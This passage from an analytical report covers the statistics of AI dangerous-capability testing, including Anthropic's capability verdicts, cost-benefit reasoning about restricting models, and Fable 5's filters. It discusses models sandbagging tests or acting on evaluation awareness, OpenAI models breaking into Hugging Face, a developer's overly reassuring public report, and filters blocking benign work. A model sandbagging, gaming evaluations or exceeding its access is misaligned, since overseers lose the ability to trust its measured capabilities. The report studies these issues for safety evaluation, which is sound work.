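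Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops as soon as it is low enough to clear the model or high enough to flag it. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same error rates. That helps if each trial occupies an expert for a day, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 is still too low for a small test to detect reliably. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

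Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model, more often start from the opposite assumption, that the model makes no difference. A small study will then usually find "no significant difference" even if the model helps a good deal. The 153-participant laboratory trial described earlier found no significant effect on completing several stages of the work, but that result alone does not show that the effect was small.

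*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers first name the smallest uplift that would worry them and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That takes about two-thirds more participants than the customary 80% chance does. To claim safety, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

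The starting assumption also determines how correcting for multiple tests affects the result. When an evaluator tests many capabilities at once, statisticians usually tighten the standard for each test to limit the chance of at least one error in the whole set. If the evaluator starts by assuming danger, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do, a tighter standard makes the model harder to clear. With ten capabilities, each requires 528 clean trials instead of 299. If the evaluator starts by assuming no effect, the same correction makes danger harder to detect, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends applying it leniently and publishing the uncorrected results too.

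### Why one expert campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

A developer needs fewer trials when each one distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur's hypothetical campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to one ninth of their previous value. A developer using fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to cut the odds as much, if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe model and half that for an acceptable one. Three failed campaigns would meet the 0.01 standard, which requires 9,204 clean answers with fixed prompts.

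These campaigns have to be independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last, has run one trial. To run a second, somebody has to start again without knowing what the first expert tried. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

The rates of 90% and 10% are invented for illustration. To learn the real success rate against dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. If they can elicit the capability from the reference model in nine campaigns out of ten, failing to elicit it from a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it. If they succeed in only one out of ten, they would probably fail with a dangerous model too. The Frontier Model Forum includes appropriate controls and baselines in its guidance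 on valid assessments. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because testers need models they can confidently call safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible figure, which gives a cautious estimate of how strongly a failed campaign indicates that a model is safe.

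A positive control would also help most when no model has yet reached the threshold, but then there is no reference model to use. A developer could instead check that the test recognises the ability of human specialists, but people and models may fail at different things. Testing a model that has reached only a lower threshold can show that the testers are competent, but not that they would recognise the higher capability.

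### How far harm rates carry over to capability

Kaur's trial counts concern how often a model gives harmful answers, which depends on how readily it refuses as well as what it is able to do. A model that refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts may be able to answer every one. Its result is evidence about its safeguards, and a jailbreak could change that result considerably. Developers therefore test capability with versions that rarely refuse.

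A single success also means different things for the two questions. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer to 520 prompts. That result favours a harm rate of 1 in 200 over a rate of 1 in 100, since a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful answers on average. But if the question is whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, one reproducible success is nearly conclusive evidence that it can.

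A capability verdict often requires far fewer trials than Kaur's table suggests. A model that can reliably coach a novice through a laboratory task should succeed in most attempts. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that it fails three independent attempts in a row is less than 1%. The difficulty is then finding the right task and getting the model to do its best work.

Rare successes still matter when an attacker can make many attempts and recognise the one that works. An attacker can test code for breaking into a computer by running it, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could be dangerous to anyone targeted by an attacker able to make that many. A novice with 1,000 laboratory plans, only one of them sound, has no comparable way to identify it. Large trial counts are therefore more relevant to cyber thresholds than to thresholds for helping novices with biology.

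Kaur argues that a negative result barely shifts the odds between a capable and an incapable model, however many prompts the test uses ("whatever n is"). This holds if the prompts would almost never draw the ability out of a capable model. But if they would do so once in 100 prompts, 1,000 clean answers would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a basic limit of testing is that it cannot set upper bounds on capabilities. Kaur's bound of 1 in 174 is compatible with this because it covers only how often these prompts succeed, and someone with better tools might succeed much more often.

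Testers also sample only some of the tasks that a capability covers. David Duvenaud's *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* describes how hard it is to argue from a few tasks that a model will be safe under a wide variety of conditions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them. It shows that, in one setting, the number of samples needed depends on how much the test environments differ. Testing one environment more heavily cannot make up for leaving out another that behaves differently.

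### Errors that more trials cannot remove

Extra trials reduce the role of chance, but not the risk that a single cause spoils every trial. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide its ability throughout, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model then produces a clean result at least 5% of the time, whether the testers run a hundred trials or a million, and Λ cannot fall below 0.05. Neither the developer who needs 0.01 nor the one with a loss ratio of 1,000 and a 2% prior, who needs 0.049, can reach the required value by adding trials. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory: if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, all its answers reflect that strategy, which limits how much testers can learn from them together.

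Weak elicitation can also make every attempt fail for the same reason, such as when the model lacks a tool that the task requires. Testers can reduce this problem by improving the prompts and tools, giving the model more time, and checking whether its score is still rising when they stop. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct, because a model that hides its ability may also respond poorly to better tools. A positive control offers limited help, since the reference model may have no tendency to hide its ability.

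Graders who miss good answers also weaken a negative result. If graders credit only a quarter of the good answers from the model that succeeds 80% of the time, its recorded success rate is 20%, and the chance of three recorded failures in a row rises from under 1% to 51%. Testers could measure this weakness by mixing in answers from leading specialists and counting how many the graders accept.

Automated grading has similar faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the scoring of one biology test may reject some valid approaches and accept some that would not work. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

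### How late testers may notice a crossing

Developers test a succession of AI models, so a later round may detect a capability that an earlier one missed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early mathematical model of how long that could take. In the model, capabilities lie on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected. The model leaves out false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

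How densely evaluators test each capability level determines how likely they are to miss a model crossing the threshold. If tests detect capabilities at a constant rate k per level, the chance that a model has moved d levels past the threshold unnoticed is e^(−kd). With dense testing, evaluators notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 time steps, during which capability rises by half a level. At a quarter of that detection rate, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and evaluators have a nearly 10% chance of still not having noticed when models reach the top of the scale.

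The results worsen sharply if testing thins out just above the threshold. When the detection rate falls to 0.1 from level 6 onwards, the chance of missing the crossing rises from almost zero to about 10% for the testers with dense coverage up to that level, and from nearly 10% to about 40% for the others. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where testing thins out, the chance exceeds 80% for both. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and real capabilities do not lie on one scale. The example still shows that a run of negative results can reflect a lack of tests at the level that matters, and that the developer would see the same run if the models were safe.

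### The negative verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to cover only the replacement of these specialists. A model could therefore help such a team in other ways and still fall below CB-2.

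The automated tests could not rule the capability out, because the model did well on them. In one, which involved predicting and designing biological sequences, it scored on average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat them all. Anthropic regards these skills as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient, so the good scores did not establish the capability either. *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how companies generally move to harder tests as models pass the easy ones. Failure on a harder test is weaker evidence of safety, since a dangerous model might fail it too.

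The verdict therefore rested mainly on human judgement. Experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insight comparable to a world-leading specialist. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert gave a 4, but only three were chemists. Even if those three were a random sample of chemistry experts, finding no 4 among them would be compatible with as many as 63% of such experts giving one.

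Anthropic based its conclusion largely on the kinds of mistakes the model made. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted weak plans until somebody challenged them, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and presented guesses as firm estimates. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more. These observations are better evidence than a lack of success alone, because they give reasons to expect the model to fail at long projects. Better prompting and tools reduced some of the problems, but Anthropic found that the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

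Another exercise is harder to interpret. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best of the other three teams beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts the organisers' interpretation that the model largely closed the gap in expertise for this task, which counts somewhat against the negative verdict. Alternatively, the graders may have been unable to recognise specialist work. The results fit either explanation because all five teams had the model. A control would have required teams of both kinds working without it.

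Anthropic reports reduced confidence for a different reason. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model with its refusals trained out, and Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final one. Anthropic also looked for deliberate underperformance in 800 test transcripts and found no sign of it, but those transcripts came only from cyber tests and tests for the lower biological threshold, CB-1, not from the CB-2 tests.

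It remains unclear whether awareness of being tested affects such results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempts to read this awareness from a model's internal workings. In audits of behaviour, 35% of transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and 43% from its successor, Mythos 5.2, contained signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that influence a real choice. Anthropic has not measured how much this changes what the models do, and the audits did not test dangerous capabilities.

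Independent reviewers who examined the published evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They objected that the verdict depended on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. They also suspected weak elicitation in the sequence-design test, because the model had a budget of a million tokens (fragments of text), worth about $50, whereas human participants had two to three hours of skilled work. Anthropic's results partly support this suspicion. The model improved on every measure when Anthropic doubled the token budget, extended the time limit from two hours to 24 and supplied eight earlier attempts with their scores, though the earlier attempts may account for much of the gain.

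The reviewers' agreement supports Anthropic's reasoning but adds no new test evidence, because they worked from the same published results. The verdict seems reasonable on that evidence, but nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for it without knowing how often a model above CB-2 would make the same mistakes and receive the same ratings. No model known to be above CB-2 was available for comparison.

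Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5, an earlier model. Anthropic had called its negative verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those before it. Using these safeguards despite a negative verdict reduces the harm a mistaken verdict could do, since some protection is in place either way. *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites the Mythos 5 decision in proposing formal warning levels below the main thresholds.

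Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about two more models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites several of the weaknesses seen in Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and graders in its exercises gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that verdict but doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, and asks Anthropic to specify how high a result would have triggered the threshold. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how far a score of 3 is from the threshold, or whether these graders would score a model above the threshold any higher.

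## What it costs to miss a dangerous capability

If Anthropic's negative verdicts on its recent models are wrong, the harm will depend on what people do with those models and how soon somebody notices. The loss ratio treats the harm from a false reassurance as one number, but estimating it means splitting it into factors, some of which have little to do with the model.

### The factors in the cost

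A dangerous capability does harm only if someone misuses it or the model acts harmfully on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The chance of misuse depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict.

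The next factor is the size of the harm, most of which would fall on people outside the company. From this the developer should subtract the part that would have happened anyway, because other models or sources offer the same help, and the part that later detection would avert. Of what is left, only the share that safeguards would have stopped counts towards the cost of the error. In symbols, the harm that restricting a dangerous model averts is

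A = q × H × (1 − b) × (1 − d) × s

where q is the chance of a catastrophe involving the model, H is the harm if it happens, b is the share that would have happened anyway, d is the share averted by later detection, and s is the share of the remainder that safeguards would stop. If restricting costs K whether or not the model is dangerous, a false alarm costs K and a false reassurance costs A − K. The break-even probability, 1/(1 + L), then simplifies to K/A.

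Suppose a developer hosts a model that is above a biological threshold and has wrongly cleared it. A 1% chance of a catastrophic attack causing $1 trillion in harm gives an expected harm of $10 billion. If half of that would have happened anyway, the model adds $5 billion. If later detection averts half of this, $2.5 billion remains, and safeguards that stop 80% of the remainder would avert $2 billion. If restriction costs $100 million, failing to restrict the model causes a net expected loss of $1.9 billion. The loss ratio is therefore 19, and the break-even probability is 5%.

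These figures are made up, but they show which factors matter most. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Factor | Starting value | Range | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an attack | $1 trillion | $100 billion to $10 trillion | 50% to 0.5% |
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 50% to 1% |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 50% | 95% to 10% | 50% to 2.8% |
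| Share averted by later detection | 50% | 90% to 0% | 25% to 2.5% |
| Share that safeguards would stop | 80% | 20% to 95% | 20% to 4.2% |

The estimate depends most on the size of the harm, then on the chance of an attack, because reasonable people could disagree about either by a factor of 50 or more. The other factors are shares, which have a large effect only near one end of their range. For example, lowering the share of harm that would have happened anyway from 50% to zero only doubles the expected harm from missing the capability, but raising it from 95% to 99% cuts that expected harm to a fifth. A developer who argues that a rival's model offers "nearly" the same help should therefore be able to quantify the difference.

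Several of these values can also be low at once. If an attack would do $100 billion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening, restricting the model averts only $20 million in expected harm. The developer should then clear the model even if it is certainly above the threshold, which means the threshold is in the wrong place.

### What would have happened anyway

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, where AI adds to an existing danger, developers count only the added risk, which they call marginal risk. They want it measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the right baseline is often unclear. It could be a world with no AI, one with today's models, or one with only the models that competitors sell. Raman and colleagues also advise comparing a new model with an appropriate baseline, and the choice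 of baseline can reverse the decision.

Three developers with equally capable models might each reason that if it alone holds back, the other two will supply 95% of the harm. Restricting one model would then avert $200 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, so the break-even probability is 50%. If all three developers think there is a 30% chance that the models are dangerous, each clears its own. But if restricting all three models would avert half the harm, as in the original example, it would avert $2 billion at a cost of $300 million. The break-even probability for the joint decision is therefore 15%, and at 30% they should all restrict.

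Each developer's calculation is correct given what it expects the others to do. Koessler and colleagues warn of the same problem when developers count models they expect competitors to release, because each could behave recklessly partly on the assumption that the others will. A regulator can avoid this by setting one baseline for every developer. A developer acting alone can't do that, but it can at least publish the baseline it used.

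### Hosted models and released weights

If a developer mistakenly clears a dangerous hosted model, it can limit how long the harm continues by withdrawing the model. But withdrawal does not erase what users have already learned, and the developer cannot withdraw stolen copies of the weights.

If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. Detecting the danger later averts almost no harm, and the chance of misuse keeps growing while the model remains useful to attackers. In the example, suppose publishing the weights raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 3% and reduces the share of harm that detection averts from 50% to zero. Keeping the weights private and applying the safeguards would then avert $12 billion in expected harm, and the break-even probability would fall from 5% to about 0.8%. A developer who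 thought the model had a 2% chance of being dangerous could offer it through its own servers without the extra safeguards but should not publish the weights.

Releasing a capable model's weights also gives other developers less reason to restrict theirs, because a larger share of the harm from any later model would have happened anyway. The first release therefore does more damage than an assessment of that model alone would suggest.

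Hosting a model helps only if the developer is monitoring how the model is used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. This was a gap in safeguards, not a mistaken verdict about a model's capabilities, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer will notice and fix a problem within weeks.

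### Why the risk is hard to estimate

If developers could estimate these factors well, they could limit risk directly by setting a risk threshold. For example, they might require that a model raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by no more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns what society cares about, and it would let developers hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard.

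There have been few incidents to learn from, so assessors have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are weakest for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. Nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about potential attackers. An assessor at a company may therefore know a good deal about the last factor in the formula and very little about the first.

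Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge each step towards a biological attack, so that no single assessor can steer the final figure. This makes deliberate bias harder, but errors still multiply if the assessors are all too optimistic. If they put each of three steps at half its true likelihood, the combined estimate is one-eighth of what it should be.

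Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk to accept. In the UK nuclear industry, the regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model.

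Developers' published risk ratings are seldom precise enough for such a calculation. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

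### The argument that catastrophe should decide

One response to this uncertainty is to stop weighing the two errors and give priority to avoiding catastrophe. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model above some capability thresholds could contribute to vast and permanent harm, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a lasting loss of human control over AI.
2. A false alarm costs time and money, but the developer can lift the restriction after learning that the model is safe.
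3. Tests often cannot rule out that a model is above the threshold.
4. If one choice risks a permanent catastrophe and the other only a recoverable loss, avoiding the catastrophe comes first, however unlikely it is.

A developer who accepts all four should restrict every model for which it can't rule out the capability, however low the probability. The argument from catastrophe is therefore stricter than minimising expected cost. In the worked example, a developer minimising expected cost would clear the model at any probability below the break-even point of 0.5%, even with $10 trillion of harm.

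The reasoning resembles the precautionary principle in environmental policy. Under the mild version that governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Raman and colleagues take a position between the two, urging developers to build margins of safety into their thresholds and to err on the side of safety when data is limited.

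### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation creates risks too. A rule against taking any serious risk therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. Strict drug testing, for instance, protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

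Applied to AI, the objection is that a false alarm can do more harm than wasting time and money. A restricted model might have helped defenders find flaws in their software before attackers did, or sped up work on a vaccine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader case against stopping AI development. He argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that AI is likely to be among the best defences against other AI. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in that conclusion, but he also argues in the same essay that developers should slow down.

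Even small risks from restricting a model can matter a good deal. If restricting the model in the example raised the chance of another $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, that would add $100 million to the cost of restriction and double the break-even probability to 10%. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats any rule that counts the catastrophes on only one side of the decision. It does not show that the risks on each side are equal, and a developer who compares them may still find clearing the model much more dangerous. The next section examines what restrictions cost in practice, including the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

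### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

Other objections are to the idea that avoiding a catastrophe comes first, however unlikely the catastrophe is. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises an enormous reward tomorrow in return for the victim's wallet today. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until its expected value exceeds the wallet's value, and a victim who simply maximises expected value then has to hand over the wallet.

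A developer can end up in the same position. If the lives of all 8 billion people are valued at $10 million each, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would therefore have an expected cost of $80 million, nearly as much as restricting the model in the example. Counting future generations would make that figure far higher. No test of an AI model could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the decision would depend on the number with the least evidence behind it. Someone else could suggest an equally tiny chance that the model would have prevented extinction if it hadn't been restricted.

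If the loss has no limit, the decision rule stops working. The break-even probability falls to zero, so the developer would have to restrict every model, because no test can bring the chance of danger to exactly zero. But a restricted model might still leak or escape, so restricting it would also carry an infinite expected loss, and the difference between two infinite losses is undefined.

An expected loss can be unlimited even if every possible loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman made this point about climate change in 2009. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion loss, and so on. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit if the steps never end.

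### Bounds, waiting and irreversible harm

The simplest reply is that harm has a limit. If the series stops at $100 quadrillion, slightly more than the figure for extinction, it has six steps and adds up to $60 billion. The break-even probability in the example then falls from 5% to about 0.8%, so catastrophe weighs heavily in the decision but doesn't settle it. However, the choice of limit is a value judgement, and people who give great weight to future generations will reject this one as far too low.

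The alternative of ignoring any probability below some cutoff works badly for repeated decisions. A thousand releases that each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe have a combined chance of nearly 10%, yet a developer who considered them one at a time could dismiss every one. Aviation regulators don't dismiss small probabilities. Koessler and colleagues note that the American limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. But a tiny probability in aviation can rest on good statistics, while the same figure for an AI model would be little more than a guess.

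The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher offered a better reason for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If one choice is permanent, the other isn't, and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called option value. Suppose the developer considering publishing weights faces $12 billion of avertable harm if the model is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 0.5%. Publishing now has an expected cost of $60 million, while never publishing costs $100 million, so publishing looks better.

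Now suppose the developer could wait three months, at a cost of $10 million, for a test that will show conclusively whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish the model if it proved safe and restrict it otherwise, at an expected total cost of $10.5 million. Waiting is clearly the best option. It remains the best, at about $40 million, if the test catches only half of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If no better evidence is coming, though, waiting only adds $10 million to the expected cost. Option value therefore supports delaying for a test, but not delaying indefinitely.

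Precaution can also be limited to the cases that best justify it. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the downsides of precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), set out when to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond that option's guaranteed minimum, and find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. Those outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes cases like Bostrom's mugger.

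Publishing the weights of a model that might help people make a biological weapon comes closest to meeting these conditions. It may not meet the condition of caring little about the gains, since a patient waiting for a new drug may care about them very much. A hosted model with strong cyber skills meets the conditions less well, because the developer can withdraw it and many attacks do limited damage.

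Safety regulators in several industries already combine a firm limit with a weighing of costs. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, no saving justifies a risk above the upper limit. Below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics consider this standard vague. Applied to AI, it would ban some irreversible releases outright and strongly favour safety in other decisions. The argument from catastrophe can support about that much, but not much more than that.

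### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's assessment of how much AI was speeding up its own research is a recent case of reassurance that went beyond the evidence. The threshold is an early warning. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years of progress at the baseline pace in a single year, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do at that point, including recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems.

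In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report, from February. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed only because of other evidence, some of it from its own tests.

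Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

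"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97 but leaves out how close the figure is to two. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the error could go either way, the chance that the true value is above two is a little under 50%. It would be somewhat lower if Anthropic was right about the direction of the error. A developer who thought both errors equally bad could still reasonably conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, but one with a break-even probability of 5% should have acted as though it had.

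On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It also thought the public report had understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The August statement was therefore too reassuring, but nobody has established that it was a false reassurance in the strict sense.

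METR published a broader study on the same day. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

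In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. This does not prove the August assessment wrong, because a forecast made in November is weak evidence of the situation in July. Zinner explains that the policy allows for forecasts because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks reveal it. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

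No catastrophe followed the August report, which is unsurprising given METR's view that the risk was low. The episode therefore provides no estimate of how much harm a serious miss would do, and it doesn't show that such misses do little harm. In the worked example, a developer could clear a dangerous model and still see no catastrophe 99 times out of 100.

The delay in correcting the public account may have mattered more than its length in months would imply. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and METR's review, and during that time the public had only the more reassuring version. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made progress in those months that would previously have taken more than seven.

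## What needless restrictions cost

The worked example's $100 million cost for restricting a model was invented, and real figures are scarce. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released to the public in June 2026 with unusually strict filters and went offline three days later after a US government order.

### What counts as the cost of a false alarm

A restriction has four direct drawbacks. Users lose some or all of the model's abilities, and they get the model later. The developer spends staff time and computing power on safeguards. Some protective work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do or developing a medicine, also goes undone, and this can harm people who never use the model.

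Warranted restrictions impose the same burdens as needless ones. The burden of OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra, for example, did not come from a false alarm, because OpenAI later found that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Benign requests blocked by a filter count as losses from a false alarm only if the model is below the capability threshold. If it is, everything else spent on the filter counts too.

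A developer deciding whether to restrict a model should count blocked benign requests as a downside, whether or not the model is dangerous.

A more precise filter therefore justifies restricting a model at a lower probability of danger. In the worked example, restricting a dangerous model prevents $2 billion in expected harm and costs $100 million, so the break-even probability is 5%. If $60 million of that cost comes from blocked benign requests and a better filter eliminates 85% of that $60 million, the total cost falls to $49 million and the break-even probability to about 2.5%. If the new filter also misses more harmful requests, so that safeguards stop 70% of the remaining harm instead of 80%, the break-even probability is 2.8%.

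### Fable 5's filters at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, while Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that check requests and answers. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic said that it had set the filters cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

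Anthropic's earlier biology filters covered a narrow set of weapons-related questions. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers, so Fable 5 rerouted almost all biology requests. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

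The filters interrupt some users far more often than the 5% average suggests. If 4% of sessions involve biology or security work and the filters interrupt all of them, the average is only 4%, but a biologist can hardly use the model. Outside tests found this kind of concentration. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The average also includes requests that the filters were right to stop, so it is not an error rate.

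A user whose request is rerouted still gets an answer, so the loss is only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Anthropic expects Opus to be helpful with most legitimate requests that Fable 5 blocks. But the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, so one mistaken block can affect many later answers. The loss can be greater in automated work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on any task that the filters interrupted. It scored 17.1% overall, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. The published scores don't show how much of that gap the filters caused.

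Users objected to the restrictions from the start. Many security experts found that Fable 5 blocked essentially any prompt about their field, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Developers also complained of blocks on ordinary back-end programming, though Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes that nobody had measured how often this happened.

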